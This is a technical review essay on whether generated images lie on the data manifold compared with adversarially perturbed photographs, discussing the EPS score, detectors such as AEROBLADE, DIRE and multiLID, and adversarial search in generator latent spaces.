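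Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, but one can apply the formula to each direction separately. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation along the manifold, where images vary with a standard deviation of 0.25, shifts the score by about 16 times the perturbation's size. A perturbation off the manifold, where the standard deviation is only 0.004, or one brightness level, shifts the score by about 2,400 times its size. The score is thus about 150 times as sensitive to movement off the manifold as along it.

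This makes EPS a sensible description for the purpose. But the derivation doesn't depend on ε fooling a classifier. Random noise also moves an image almost straight off the manifold, so it should change EPS a lot too.

### Attacks, or any small change?

The 2023 experiments show how much EPS helps compared with using pixels alone. The table gives results for ImageNet images attacked with a nominal bound of 4/255. Each figure is the probability that the method rates a random attacked image as more unusual than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. The ℓ2 attacks limit the straight-line length of the perturbation instead of the largest change to any pixel value.

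| Method | PGD | Fast gradient, ℓ2 | Basic iterative, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels with a trained kernel | 0.714 | 0.718 | 0.713 |
| Length of the score at one noise level | 0.897 | 0.883 | 0.676 |
| Length of EPS | 0.998 | 0.819 | 0.717 |
| EPS with a trained kernel | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The length of EPS alone, which requires no training on adversarial images, detects PGD almost every time at this bound, so the trained kernel does not create the distance between clean and adversarial images. But the kernel matters much more for small perturbations. At a bound of 1/255, the length of EPS scored only 0.61 against PGD, while EPS with the kernel scored 0.96.

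The results for a robust classifier suggest that EPS responds to changes to the pixels, not to their effect on the label. Zhang and colleagues used PGD with a bound of 4/255 to attack an adversarially trained WideResNet on CIFAR-10. Three detectors based on classifier features scored only 0.59, 0.75 and 0.76, compared with between 0.90 and 0.99 for an ordinary classifier. EPS scored 1.000 with both classifiers.

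Zhang and colleagues suggest that the other detectors may have failed because adversarial images rarely deceive a robust classifier. This implies that the classifier still labelled many of their "adversarial" images correctly. If so, the images that didn't fool the classifier differed from clean images as clearly as those that did.

An attack designed to evade the detector supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues modified PGD to raise the classifier's loss while keeping the MMD low. When they gave the MMD the greatest weight, the attack fooled the classifier only 4% of the time, compared with 96% without that term, but the detector still scored 0.915. Unless they counted only successful attacks, nearly all the images that the detector rated as unusual did not fool the classifier.

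EPS also depends little on which images the diffusion model was trained on. When Zhang and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet to compute EPS for CIFAR-10 images, EPS scored 0.999 against PGD at a bound of 2/255, compared with 0.997 using a model trained on CIFAR-10. If EPS mainly measured distance from the manifold of CIFAR-10 images, the ImageNet model should have done noticeably worse. A likely explanation is that EPS responds to a property that photographs in general share, such as the way neighbouring pixels vary together, and that attacks disturb this property.

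### A kernel trained on attacks

To compare EPS values, the 2023 paper used a kernel of the same form as that of Gao and colleagues, but with EPS in place of pixels:

k(x, y) = [(1 − c) · κ(φ(S(x)), φ(S(y))) + c] · q(S(x), S(y)).

Here κ and q are Gaussian kernels, c is a number between 0 and 1, and φ is a neural network. Gao and colleagues took φ from an existing classifier, while Zhang and colleagues trained φ to separate clean from adversarial images.

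The training set contained 10,000 clean images, 20,000 adversarial images and no generated images. Half of the adversarial images came from the fast gradient sign method and half from its ℓ2 version, all with a bound of 1/255. The code that Zhang and colleagues released with the 2023 paper follows the same procedure, training the kernel on these two attacks and then comparing each test image with 500 clean ones.

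Such a kernel may miss flaws that occur only in generated images. Suppose EPS had just two components, a and b, and attacks changed a while generators got b wrong. Training would make the kernel sensitive to a, but nothing in training would require sensitivity to b. If b varied a lot among clean photographs, ignoring it would make the clean images look more alike and the attacks easier to detect. The kernel might end up with a bandwidth of 1 for a and 30 for b. An attack that moved a by 3 would then reduce the similarity to an otherwise identical image from 1 to 0.01, but a generator's error of 3 in b would reduce it only to 0.995.

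The kernel can in theory still detect any difference in EPS, because q compares the full EPS values and keeps the kernel characteristic, but a difference that the kernel is barely sensitive to will not be visible in a histogram of 500 images. The kernel generalised well to attacks outside its training set, including ten other attack methods and perturbations up to eight times as large. But all of these attacks were small changes made to photographs to mislead a classifier. The errors in generated images may have a completely different form, so these results are little evidence of how well the kernel would detect them.

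It is unclear whether the 2024 comparison used this kernel, because Zhang and colleagues name neither the kernel nor the diffusion model that computed EPS. Reusing both from 2023 would have been natural, since the reference set again has 500 clean images, but the plotted MMD values are too large for the 2023 kernel without some adjustment. That kernel never exceeds 1, so the squared MMD cannot exceed 2 and the MMD cannot exceed about 1.41. In the first version of the 2024 paper, the MMD axis runs from 2.6 to 4.6 for CIFAR-10 and from 2.1 to 4.1 for ImageNet.

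They must therefore have rescaled the values or used a different kernel. Multiplying every value by the same number would not affect the overlap or the objection about blindness. A different kernel might avoid the objection if they did not train it on attacks, but a standard Gaussian kernel has the same upper limit, so it would not explain the numbers either.

### Shared manifold or shared model?

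Zhang and colleagues attribute the overlap to the generator's latent space matching the data manifold. On this view, generated images have a normal EPS because they are like photographs. Alternatively, because EPS is computed from a diffusion model's score, it may be normal for the output of diffusion models whether or not that output lies on the data manifold.

This alternative is most plausible for ImageNet. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues computed EPS for ImageNet using guided diffusion, the same type of model that generated the ImageNet images in the main 2024 comparison. If the 2024 comparison also used guided diffusion to compute EPS, the network used to score the images was closely related to the one that generated them, and might have been the same network.

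A diffusion model generates an image by following its own score through lower and lower noise levels, and EPS uses the last of these levels. The network has therefore already removed from the finished image whatever it would treat as abnormal at those levels. If the network has learned a surface slightly displaced from the true data manifold, its samples lie on that surface and its score points towards it, so the score can't be used to detect that the samples are off the true manifold.

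However, a shared error would not necessarily make the two groups overlap. MMD compares the EPS of a generated image with the EPS of clean images, not with zero. If the learned surface were far from the true one, the score would push clean photographs towards the learned surface, and the EPS of generated images would lack this push. A sensitive kernel could detect the difference. The shared-model explanation therefore works only if the two surfaces are close or the kernel is largely insensitive to this kind of difference, as a kernel trained only on attacks could easily be.

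The explanation is weaker for CIFAR-10 because the 2023 paper used Score SDE, a different diffusion model from both the consistency model and Improved Diffusion. But all three learn to generate images by reversing the addition of noise, and training on the same dataset may have given them some of the same errors.

ProGAN provides the best check because it isn't a diffusion model and wasn't trained using a score. If ProGAN images overlap with clean ones, a diffusion model recognising its own output can't fully explain the overlap. This supports Zhang and colleagues' case, though they tested ProGAN only on ImageNet.

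The ProGAN result is good evidence against the explanation that the scoring model is biased towards images from related models, but not against the broader explanation that EPS and its kernel detect little except small perturbations. ProGAN dates from 2017, and its images are usually less convincing than those of guided diffusion. If their scores are nevertheless as normal as those of a much better generator's images, either both generators are close to the manifold or the measure is insensitive to their distance from it. EPS may depend only on whether neighbouring pixels vary naturally, which almost any competent generator should achieve.

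### The missing controls

The comparison changes both the source of the image and whether it is perturbed. The clean and generated images have no perturbation, while every adversarial image is a photograph with a perturbation added. Zhang and colleagues tested only three of the six combinations in this table.

| | Unaltered | Random noise, up to 4/255 | Attack, up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Reference for "normal" | Not reported | Apart from clean images |
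| Generated image | Overlaps with clean images | Not reported | Not reported |

The most useful addition would be photographs with harmless random noise. If they were as far from clean images as adversarial ones are, the histograms would show that EPS detects small changes in general, not adversarial ones specifically. This outcome is likely, given the Gaussian calculation and the experiments with the robust classifier. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues used noisy images to train the three rival detectors, but they do not report how their own method rates such images. Other harmless changes, such as blurring or strong compression, would also be worth testing, since Grosse and colleagues found that blurring digits raised a pixel-based MMD more than any attack did.

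Noise would need to be as large as the attack's perturbation. A PGD perturbation often changes many pixel values by nearly the full 4/255, whereas noise drawn uniformly between −4/255 and 4/255 typically has only about 58% of the maximum length. Changing every value by exactly 4/255, up or down at random, would give the maximum length without depending on any classifier.

Attacking generated images would show whether their origin affects their EPS. Suppose a classifier labels a generated frog correctly, and PGD then alters the frog until the label is wrong. If the altered frog falls among the adversarial photographs in the histogram, EPS separates altered from unaltered images, whatever their source. The original result would then mean only that a generator does not normally add a PGD-like perturbation to its own samples. If attacked frogs stayed close to clean images instead, EPS would be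 responding to something that generated images have and photographs lack, which would support the shared-model explanation.

A third control would replace EPS with features that do not come from a diffusion model, using the same images. These could come from a network trained to recognise objects in a different dataset, or from simple statistics of neighbouring pixels. The kernel would need to be the same for all three groups and not trained on attacks. If generated images and photographs still overlapped under several such sets of features, the overlap would be much harder to attribute to diffusion scores. If the overlap disappeared, that would show that generated images differ from photographs in ways that EPS misses, even if adversarial images differed more.

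## Are generated images on the data manifold by other measures?

Several measures that do not use EPS distinguish generated images from photographs, even when the images come from the kinds of generator whose output Zhang and colleagues found to overlap with clean images. This is evidence that such images do not lie exactly on the data manifold. They may still be close to it, because a detector can pick up a difference much smaller than an adversarial perturbation.

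A generator's random samples lie near a surface called the *model manifold*. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion requires this surface to coincide with the data manifold. A generator may miss part of the data manifold, which does not harm the samples it does produce, or it may produce images off the data manifold. A detector may respond to either fault, so its response does not by itself show that the samples are off the manifold.

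### Reconstruction by a model's own autoencoder

Every image from a latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion is an output of the model's decoder. Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, used this to detect such images. They pass an image x through the model's encoder E and decoder D and measure the reconstruction error,

Δ(x) = d(x, D(E(x))).

The distance d compares the two images using features from a network trained to classify ImageNet, and it agrees fairly well with human judgements of similarity. Ricker and colleagues' intuitive explanation is that the decoder's outputs form a limited manifold, so a generated image, which is already on it, comes back almost unchanged, while a photograph moves to the closest point on it.

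The test compared 1,000 images from each of seven models with 1,000 photographs. The table gives the average precision for four of the models. Average precision would be 1 if every generated image had a lower error than every photograph, and about 0.5 if the ranking were random.

| Autoencoder used | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Kandinsky 2.1 | Midjourney 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
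| Stable Diffusion 1 | 0.991 | 0.777 | 0.878 | 0.933 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.722 | 0.996 | 0.879 | 0.998 |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 0.552 | 0.623 | 0.999 | 0.882 |

Taking the lowest of the three errors for each image gave a mean of 0.992 over the seven models. For almost every Stable Diffusion and Kandinsky image, the lowest error came from the autoencoder that produced it. Midjourney's autoencoder is not public, but Stable Diffusion 2's gave the lowest error for at least 99.5% of Midjourney images, so the two autoencoders are probably similar.

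These results are good evidence that each autoencoder has its own manifold and that photographs lie off it, but they do not show that generated images lie off the data manifold. The errors come largely from fine detail, which a compressed code cannot fully store. If a decoder left out only sensor noise, its images would be easy to detect this way, yet they would be closer to the underlying surface than real photographs are.

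### Reconstruction by a diffusion model

*DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2023) had earlier proposed a similar test using a whole diffusion model. The test turns an image into noise by running the model's deterministic process backwards, then runs the process forwards to reconstruct the image. The difference between the original and the reconstruction is the diffusion reconstruction error, or DIRE. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) explains that an image generated by a diffusion model should lie close to that model's manifold and be easy for the model to reconstruct.

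Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on the differences for bedroom photographs and for bedroom images generated by ADM (also called guided diffusion). The classifier's average accuracy was 99.9% on images from eight diffusion models, seven of which were not used in training.

Ricker and colleagues found that this figure was due to file formats, so it is not evidence about manifolds. Wang and colleagues had saved the differences for photographs as JPEG files, which lose some detail, and those for generated images as PNG files, which do not. When Ricker and colleagues converted the PNG files to JPEG, accuracy fell to about 50% because the classifier labelled almost everything as real. They then took the differences for 1,000 generated bedrooms, labelled half of them "real" and saved that half as JPEG. The classifier told the two halves apart with 99.9% accuracy, although all the images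 were generated.

DIRE also does not, in theory, measure an image's distance from the model manifold. The backward process follows a curve from the image to noise, and the forward process follows the same curve back. If the steps were small enough, any image would return to itself, even an image of static. The error comes largely from taking coarse steps, though it may well be larger away from the manifold, where the curve can change direction quickly.

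*Detecting Generated Images by Fitting Natural Image Distributions* retested both methods on nine ImageNet generators. It reports the probability that a detector rates a random generated image as more suspicious than a random photograph, so guessing would score 50%. DIRE scored 52.7% and AEROBLADE 57.9%. AEROBLADE did much better on DiT (85.9%), which uses Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, than on BigGAN (44.4%), which has no autoencoder. This difference would be expected if AEROBLADE tests closeness to particular models' manifolds. *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) lists dependence on the reconstructing model as one of two main limitations of such methods.

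### Starting from photographs

A better test of whether generated images leave the data manifold would start from photographs. *Detecting Generated Images by Fitting Natural Image Distributions* does this with DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled natural images. DINOv2 learned to produce similar features for an image and for slightly altered versions of it, such as cropped, recoloured or blurred copies. The paper treats these alterations as movements along the data manifold. A photograph's features should therefore hardly change when it is altered, but training doesn't ensure this for images off the manifold, so a large change suggests that the image is generated.

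The basic method averages over 20 random alterations and needs no generated images for training. A second version trains an extra network to push the features of generated images away from those of photographs. The table uses the same measure as the retest.

| Source of generated images | Basic method | Trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Guided diffusion (ADM) | 88.9% | 92.7% |
| Latent diffusion | 78.9% | 88.9% |
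| DiT | 75.3% | 85.9% |
| BigGAN | 92.8% | 98.9% |
| Average of nine ImageNet generators | 87.1% | 93.8% |
| Frames from Sora videos | 87.7% | 91.7% |

The result for guided diffusion is the most relevant, because this type of model produced the ImageNet images that overlapped with clean ones under EPS. When measured with DINOv2 features, guided diffusion images usually look less natural than photographs.

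However, the method's geometric explanation is less well supported than its results. It is not clear that blurring a photograph moves it along the manifold. The score also depends heavily on the network, averaging 62.8% with the smallest version of DINOv2 and 87.1% with the second largest. DINOv2's training data included ImageNet photographs, which may partly explain why its features are more stable for them. The paper also illustrates that the gap between generated and natural images shrinks as generators improve.

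Work on *fingerprints*, the consistent traces that a generator leaves in its images, uses the data manifold more explicitly. *ManiFPT* (2024) defined a generator's fingerprint by how its samples deviate from the data manifold. Song and Itti (2025), in *Riemannian-Geometric Fingerprints of Generative Models*, extended the definition to curved spaces. The artifact in a generated image x is

a(x) = x − x*,

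where x* is the projection of x onto the data manifold, and the fingerprint is the set of artifacts over everything the generator produces.

Because the true manifold is unknown, Song and Itti train a variational autoencoder on real images. They measure the length of a path in its latent space by how much the decoded image changes along the path. To estimate x*, they find the real images nearest to x and average them using these path lengths. They then use a classifier to predict the generator from the artifact.

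A classifier using artifacts defined relative to a manifold identified the source of an image with 78.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the sources were about a dozen generators plus real images and guessing would give about 8%. Its accuracy was 74.7% on CelebA, a dataset of faces, and 65.8% and 67.1% on two higher-resolution datasets. A competing classifier that did not use a manifold reached 62.2% on CIFAR-10, so the artifacts are useful for telling the sources apart.

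If generators trained on the same photographs produce images that a classifier can tell apart, at most one of them can match the distribution of photographs exactly. But all their images could still lie on the manifold, since the generators might differ only in how often they produce each kind of image, such as frogs. The estimated artifacts don't reliably measure distance from the manifold either, because CIFAR-10 is too sparse for an average of neighbouring images to approximate the manifold.

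### Distances to neighbours

In *Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2023) adapted a method designed to detect adversarial examples. The method, multiLID, uses the same ratios of neighbour distances as the usual estimate of intrinsic dimension, but keeps their logarithms separate instead of averaging them:

mᵢ(x) = −log(dᵢ/d_k), for i = 1, …, k,

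where dᵢ is the distance to the i-th neighbour. With ten neighbours and features from eight layers of a network, each image gets 80 numbers. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, learns to separate generated images from photographs using these numbers.

The features come from an untrained ResNet-18, so they do not reflect what a classifier has learned about cats and trucks. Lorenz and colleagues found that trained weights gave similar accuracy, but using pixels directly worked poorly.

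With 800 training images per class, the method distinguished real bedroom images from those generated by each of seven diffusion models with 100% accuracy, to the nearest percentage point. It was equally accurate at identifying which model had produced an image. These scores could come from differences in file format, as with DIRE. Lorenz and colleagues compressed and blurred both real and generated images, and accuracy remained high if the training data included similar changes. This makes a file-format explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

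A detector trained on images from one diffusion model did badly on images from others. It seems to learn how that model's images differ from photographs. If all generated images were off the data manifold in the same way, and the detector measured this, it should have worked on the other models' images too.

### Current generators

Old detectors often fail on new generators. *Fleet* (2026) tested five detectors on ProGAN and on Nano Banana Pro, a recent image model from Google.

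| Detector | ProGAN images detected | Nano Banana Pro images detected | Real images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreqNet | 100.0% | 57.6% | 25.0% |
| CLIPDetection | 98.8% | 56.6% | 24.2% |
| AIDE | 99.5% | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| SAFE | 100.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| PLM | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.2–0.3% |

Other detectors still recognise the newer images, so this doesn't mean that the images lie on the data manifold. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares twelve detectors, some of them retrained versions of others, on 33 generators that were not in its training data. Accuracy on images from Nano Banana Pro ranged from 28% to 95%. SAFE and PLM probably miss these images because they rely on traces that older generators left.

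Images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 were harder to detect, with accuracy ranging from 49% to 76%, whereas the best detector reached 99.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.3. The images may be closer to the data manifold, or the detectors may rely on the wrong traces, and detector failure alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

In the 2024 comparison, ProGAN images overlapped with clean ones under EPS, yet specialised detectors find almost every ProGAN image. Many of these detectors were trained on ProGAN images, but that training could only work because there was a difference to learn. Unless that difference lies in the files and not in the images, EPS and its kernel must be largely insensitive to it.

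### One method for adversarial and generated images

*Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds* (Lorenz, Durall and Keuper, 2024) uses the procedure behind DIRE, a detector of generated images, to detect adversarial images instead. The method runs an image backwards through a diffusion model until it becomes noise, then regenerates it, by default in 1,000 steps. A ResNet classifier takes the regenerated image, rather than its difference from the original, and decides whether the original was clean or attacked.

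They used 10,000 clean images and 10,000 successful attacks, with no overlap between the two sets, and kept 10% for testing. The results below use a perturbation bound of 4/255.

| Dataset | AutoAttack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.4% | 95.4% |
| ImageNet | 95.8% | 99.1% |

For ImageNet attacks with a bound of 1/255, the detector's accuracy was 96.3% on AutoAttack and 93.2% on PGD. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, was the hardest to detect, at 88.9%. The detector was 99.9% accurate on DiffAttack, which alters an image in a diffusion model's latent space. However, DiffAttack images are the output of a generative model, so the detector may have recognised that instead of the attack.

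Lorenz and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples lie off the manifold that the diffusion model has learned. Their results show that attacked images can still be told apart from clean ones after regeneration, but this does not by itself establish the conclusion. With small enough steps, regeneration returns every image unchanged, including any perturbation, and the detector becomes an ordinary classifier trained on clean and attacked images.

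The effect of the number of steps is consistent with this. For PGD with a bound of 1/255, accuracy was 53% with 250 steps, 80% with 500, 93% with 1,000 and 96% with 2,000. Perhaps coarse steps blur away the perturbation and fine steps preserve it. If so, the diffusion model adds little. MultiLID did almost as well without one, detecting AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with 96.4% accuracy. Training the same ResNet on images that had not gone through the diffusion model would test this directly.

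The detector did poorly on kinds of attack that were not in its training data, just as multiLID did poorly when it was trained on one generator and tested on another. In both cases, the detector seems to learn the traces of particular attacks or generators rather than a general measure of distance from the manifold.

Researchers have used both multiLID and the invert-and-regenerate procedure to separate adversarial images from photographs, and also to separate generated images from photographs. Detection by either method therefore does not by itself show that adversarial images lie off the data manifold while generated images lie on it. It also does not show that the two kinds of image are similar, because a separate classifier was trained for each task.

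### Why an imperfect model may stay near the data

There are theoretical reasons to expect diffusion samples to stay close to the data despite errors in the trained network. In *When and how can inexact generative models still sample from the data manifold?*, Chandramoorthy and de Clercq (2025) treat generation as a sequence of small movements that carry a point from noise to an image. They start with a model whose movements are exactly right and add a small error χᵢ to the movement at each step i. For data with a smooth density ρ, the resulting change in density at an image x is proportional to

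−ρ(x) · Σ (div χᵢ + χᵢ · sᵢ).

The sum is over the steps, and we evaluate each term at the point the path to x passes through at that step. At that point, div χᵢ measures how much the error spreads points apart, and sᵢ is the score.

The most important factor is ρ(x), which is zero wherever the data have no probability, so the change is zero there too. Very small errors redistribute probability among images that were already possible, for instance producing too many cats and too few trucks.

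However, "very small" is a strict condition. Suppose photographs scatter around a surface with a standard deviation of one brightness level. If an error shifts all samples perpendicular to the surface, the change in density is proportional to the shift only while the shift is much less than one level. The theorem therefore does not rule out a shift of one or two levels, which a person could not see but a detector might easily detect.

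Chandramoorthy and de Clercq also explain which generators are robust in this way. Small changes to a point's position grow or shrink during generation, depending on their direction. The directions in which they grow most, or shrink least, are the leading *Lyapunov vectors*. The model is *aligned* if these directions run along the data manifold at the end of generation, so that errors mainly move samples along the manifold. A sufficient condition for alignment is, roughly, that the last steps pull points strongly towards the manifold, and that movement along it and movement across it hardly affect each other.

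Suppose each step halves a point's distance from the manifold and leaves its position along the manifold unchanged. An error that moves the point off the manifold ten steps before the end shrinks to about a thousandth of its size, while an error along the manifold does not shrink. But if the network makes the same off-manifold error e at every step, the samples settle at a distance of 2e from the manifold, so the pull towards the manifold keeps a consistent error from growing indefinitely but does not remove it.

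In an experiment with two crescent-shaped curves, even large errors in the score moved samples mainly along the crescents. For a diffusion model trained on MNIST, changing a generated digit along the leading Lyapunov vector gave another recognisable digit, while a change of the same size along the 100th gave visible artifacts. A flow-matching generator that started from eight separate clusters of points was not robust. Alignment is therefore not guaranteed, and Chandramoorthy and de Clercq say more experiments are needed to find out how common it is.

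### Gaps that a continuous generator must cross

The support theorem assumes an exact model, but Brown and colleagues' proof about connected regions implies that a continuous generator with a connected latent space cannot be exact if the data manifold is in separate pieces.

*On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (Jang, Jha and Jha, 2019) gives a version that allows for noisy data. It considers the region where the probability density is above a threshold. If the classes are far enough apart compared with the noise, a suitable threshold gives a region for the data that contains the whole manifold and splits into separate pieces, each with at most one class. If the latent distribution is a mixture of fewer Gaussians than the manifold has pieces (most image generators use a single Gaussian), the generator's region cannot have the same number of pieces,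 so some point must be above the threshold for the generator but below it for the data.

The theorem does not establish how often a generator produces such images. Suppose one latent number determines whether an image shows a cat or a truck, and values between −0.001 and 0.001 give something in between. A random draw from a standard Gaussian falls in that range about 0.08% of the time. A sample of 500 images, the number in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, would contain no in-between images about two-thirds of the time.

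A defence that searches the latent space can still end up in the gap between parts of the data manifold. Jang and colleagues moved points 0.2 off two-dimensional curves, then searched the latent space for the generated point closest to each. With too few Gaussians in the latent distribution, some searches ended between the curves and others on the wrong curve. For two crescents, the points found were on average 0.647 from the original points, farther than the 0.2 by which those had been moved. With one Gaussian per curve and training by class, the average was 0.148. The improvement was similar for spirals and circles.

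The argument requires gaps between classes in the data. Such gaps are easy to create with curves but hard to establish for photographs. If a continuous series of natural images connects cats to trucks, there is no gap between those two classes for the generator to cross.

### How images can be close but detectable

A detector's accuracy depends on how much two distributions overlap, not on how far apart they are. With equal numbers of photographs and generated images, the best possible accuracy is

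(1 + V) / 2,

where V is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of images. An accuracy of 99% means that V is at least 0.98, so the distributions barely overlap. Yet the gap between them may be tiny.

Suppose CIFAR-10 photographs scatter around the data manifold with a standard deviation of one brightness level in every off-manifold direction. A generator produces images with the same scatter but adds one fixed pattern to all of them, which changes each pixel value by 0.3 levels and points off the manifold. The pattern has a length of √3,072 × 0.3, or about 17 levels (0.065 if pixel values run from 0 to 1). The two groups are therefore about 17 standard deviations apart in that direction, and a detector that had learned the pattern would make almost no mistakes.

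An attack that changed every value by 4 levels would move an image by 0.87, about 13 times as far. Generated images would be much closer to clean images than adversarial images are, and both would be almost perfectly detectable. With a Gaussian kernel on pixels and a bandwidth of 20, the squared MMD between the photographs and the generated images would be at most about 0.00001.

Generated images that a detector can identify may even be closer to the manifold than photographs. If a generator reproduced only 80% of the usual scatter, its images would be about 0.17 from the manifold, compared with 0.22 for photographs. The scatter is spread over about 3,000 directions, so these distances vary by only slightly more than 1% from image to image. A detector that could measure them would again be almost perfect.

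Zhang and colleagues' histograms are therefore compatible with the success of the detectors. Images from guided diffusion and ProGAN may have nearly normal fine detail under EPS and still differ from photographs in other features. The detectors' success undermines the inference that the latent space matches the data manifold because the histograms overlap. It does not contradict the ranking of generated images as closer to clean images than adversarial images are, because none of the detectors measures clean, generated and adversarial images on one scale.

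## Can a generative model also produce adversarial images?

Yes, researchers have searched the latent spaces of several generators and found images that people label correctly but classifiers mislabel. Random samples from a model trained on clean images seldom include such images, so these findings do not contradict the histograms of Zhang and colleagues, which show random samples. But the defence they built on those histograms searches the latent space, so it could find adversarial images that random sampling seldom produces.

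### How little random sampling covers

If a generator takes 512 latent numbers, each drawn from a standard Gaussian, nearly all of its latent vectors have a length close to √512, or about 22.6, so they differ mainly in direction. The chance that a new draw points within 60 degrees of any particular latent vector is less than 10⁻³⁰. Even a billion good samples therefore leave most directions untested, while a gradient-based search can reach any of them in a few hundred steps.

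This would not matter if the generator behaved equally well in every direction. There is some reason to expect this, because the generator is trained on random draws and neural networks usually vary smoothly with their inputs. But a generator can be smooth on average and still have small bad regions, just as a classifier can be accurate on test images and still have adversarial examples.

### Images that people label correctly

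Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, used a GAN that takes a class label as well as a latent vector. They fixed the class, such as a 3, and searched for latent vectors whose images the target classifier would label as another class. They kept the search close to a randomly drawn latent vector, partly to avoid repeatedly finding the same image.

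These images are generated from scratch rather than by slightly changing a photograph, so there is no original label to carry over. Song and colleagues had five paid workers label each image, and counted the image as a success only if the majority gave the requested class. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority agreed with the official label 99.6% of the time.

The first attacks targeted two MNIST classifiers with *certified* defences, which come with a proof that, for many images, no change of up to 0.1 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) can alter the label. The latent search succeeded for 86.6% of the images against one classifier and 88.8% against the other. The proofs still hold because they cover only small changes to existing images, not new images. The success rate was lowest for the digit 1, at 48.3% and 57.3%, and above 80% for every other digit.

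They also attacked adversarially trained classifiers. On CelebA, the task was to label each face female or male.

| Dataset | Accuracy on original images | Success of small pixel changes | Success of latent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% |

The last two columns are not strictly comparable. The latent search had to produce a specific wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label, but it could change the image by any amount.

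Whether these images lie on the data manifold is less clear. When workers saw a digit found by the search next to a real one, they identified the artificial digit 76.8% of the time for one certified classifier and 78.2% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. This may be because digits from a 2018 GAN generally looked artificial, rather than because of anything the search did.

Song and colleagues took the digits that fooled one adversarially trained network and tested five other classifiers on them. Accuracy ranged from 77.1% to 95.1%, with the highest from a network that had the same architecture but ordinary training. An image's position relative to the data manifold does not depend on the classifier, so position alone cannot explain why these digits were adversarial.

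Song and colleagues offer an explanation for why even a perfect generator could produce adversarial images. If a classifier's score is roughly linear in the generator's latent variables, many tiny changes to those variables can add up to a large change in the score, as happens with pixels. A generator that produced only natural images would still produce some that the classifier gets wrong.

In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) made the generator's range the data manifold by construction. They trained a StyleGAN, a type of GAN with an intermediate "style code", on photographs from ten broad ImageNet classes. They then replaced each of 76,680 photographs with the closest image they could find in the generator's range, and trained classifiers on the replacements.

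Changing each number in an image's style code by at most 0.02 cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 74.72% to 0.26%. Xiao and colleagues' comparison of pixel and latent attacks has the same figures for ImageNet, so it is not independent confirmation. This latent attack lowered accuracy almost as much as the pixel attack did, whereas Stutz and colleagues, using simpler images, had reported that on-manifold errors were much harder to find than ordinary ones.

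Training on one kind of attack gave little protection against the other:

| Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| On pixel attacks | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| On latent attacks | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| On both | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

In this setting, an image in the generator's range can still be adversarial. Even the best classifier in the table mislabelled nearly three-quarters of the images under latent attack.

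### Images unlike the training data

A generator can also produce images unrelated to its training data. In *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019) chose 128 target images of handwritten characters, faces, shoes and assorted objects. For each target, they searched the latent spaces of GANs trained on other datasets for the vector that produced the closest image.

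A GAN trained on CIFAR-10, which contains no images of shoes or handwriting, produced recognisable copies of the target images. With 512 latent numbers, the mean squared error was 0.0037, which corresponds to a typical error of about 15 brightness levels per pixel value. The typical error rose to about 26 levels with 100 latent numbers. A GAN trained on faces also produced a recognisable handwritten digit.

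Pasquini and colleagues also kept the latent vectors typical of the training distribution. They penalised differences between the moments of a vector's numbers (the averages of their powers, up to the fourth or sixth) and the moments of that distribution. They then tested whether each vector's numbers could plausibly have come from the distribution, and 99% or 100% of the vectors passed in every setting.

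That test ignores the order of the numbers in a latent vector. Shuffling them would not change the result, but the generator would produce a completely different image. A latent vector can therefore pass every test of this kind and still lie in a region that random sampling would never reach.

The method failed on GANs trained on coloured MNIST digits, where the typical error was over 50 levels, and Pasquini and colleagues found that it also failed on certain GANs with a ResNet architecture, even when they were trained on CIFAR-10. An error of 15 levels is also larger than an adversarial perturbation of 8, so these experiments do not show that a GAN can reproduce an attacked photograph precisely enough for the attack to still work. However, the error shrank as the latent space grew, and a consistency model for CIFAR-10 has 3,072 latent numbers, six times as many as the largest of these GANs.

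### When random samples are adversarial

Random samples from some models can also be adversarial, as Beerens, Higham and Higham (2024) showed in *Deceptive Diffusion*. They attacked the 60,000 MNIST training digits, succeeding with 51,918, and then trained a diffusion model on the attacked digits with their original labels.

The model generated 100 new images for each digit, and the classifier gave 93.6% of them a label other than the requested one. When the same kind of model was trained on clean digits, 99.5% of its images got the requested label, so poor image generation explains very little of the effect. The wrong labels also followed the pattern of the original attack. For example, if the attack usually made the classifier mistake a digit for an 8, the classifier usually mistook generated images of that digit for an 8 too.

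Beerens and colleagues then mixed clean and attacked digits in steps of 20%. The classifier's accuracy on the generated images fell roughly in proportion to the share of attacked digits.

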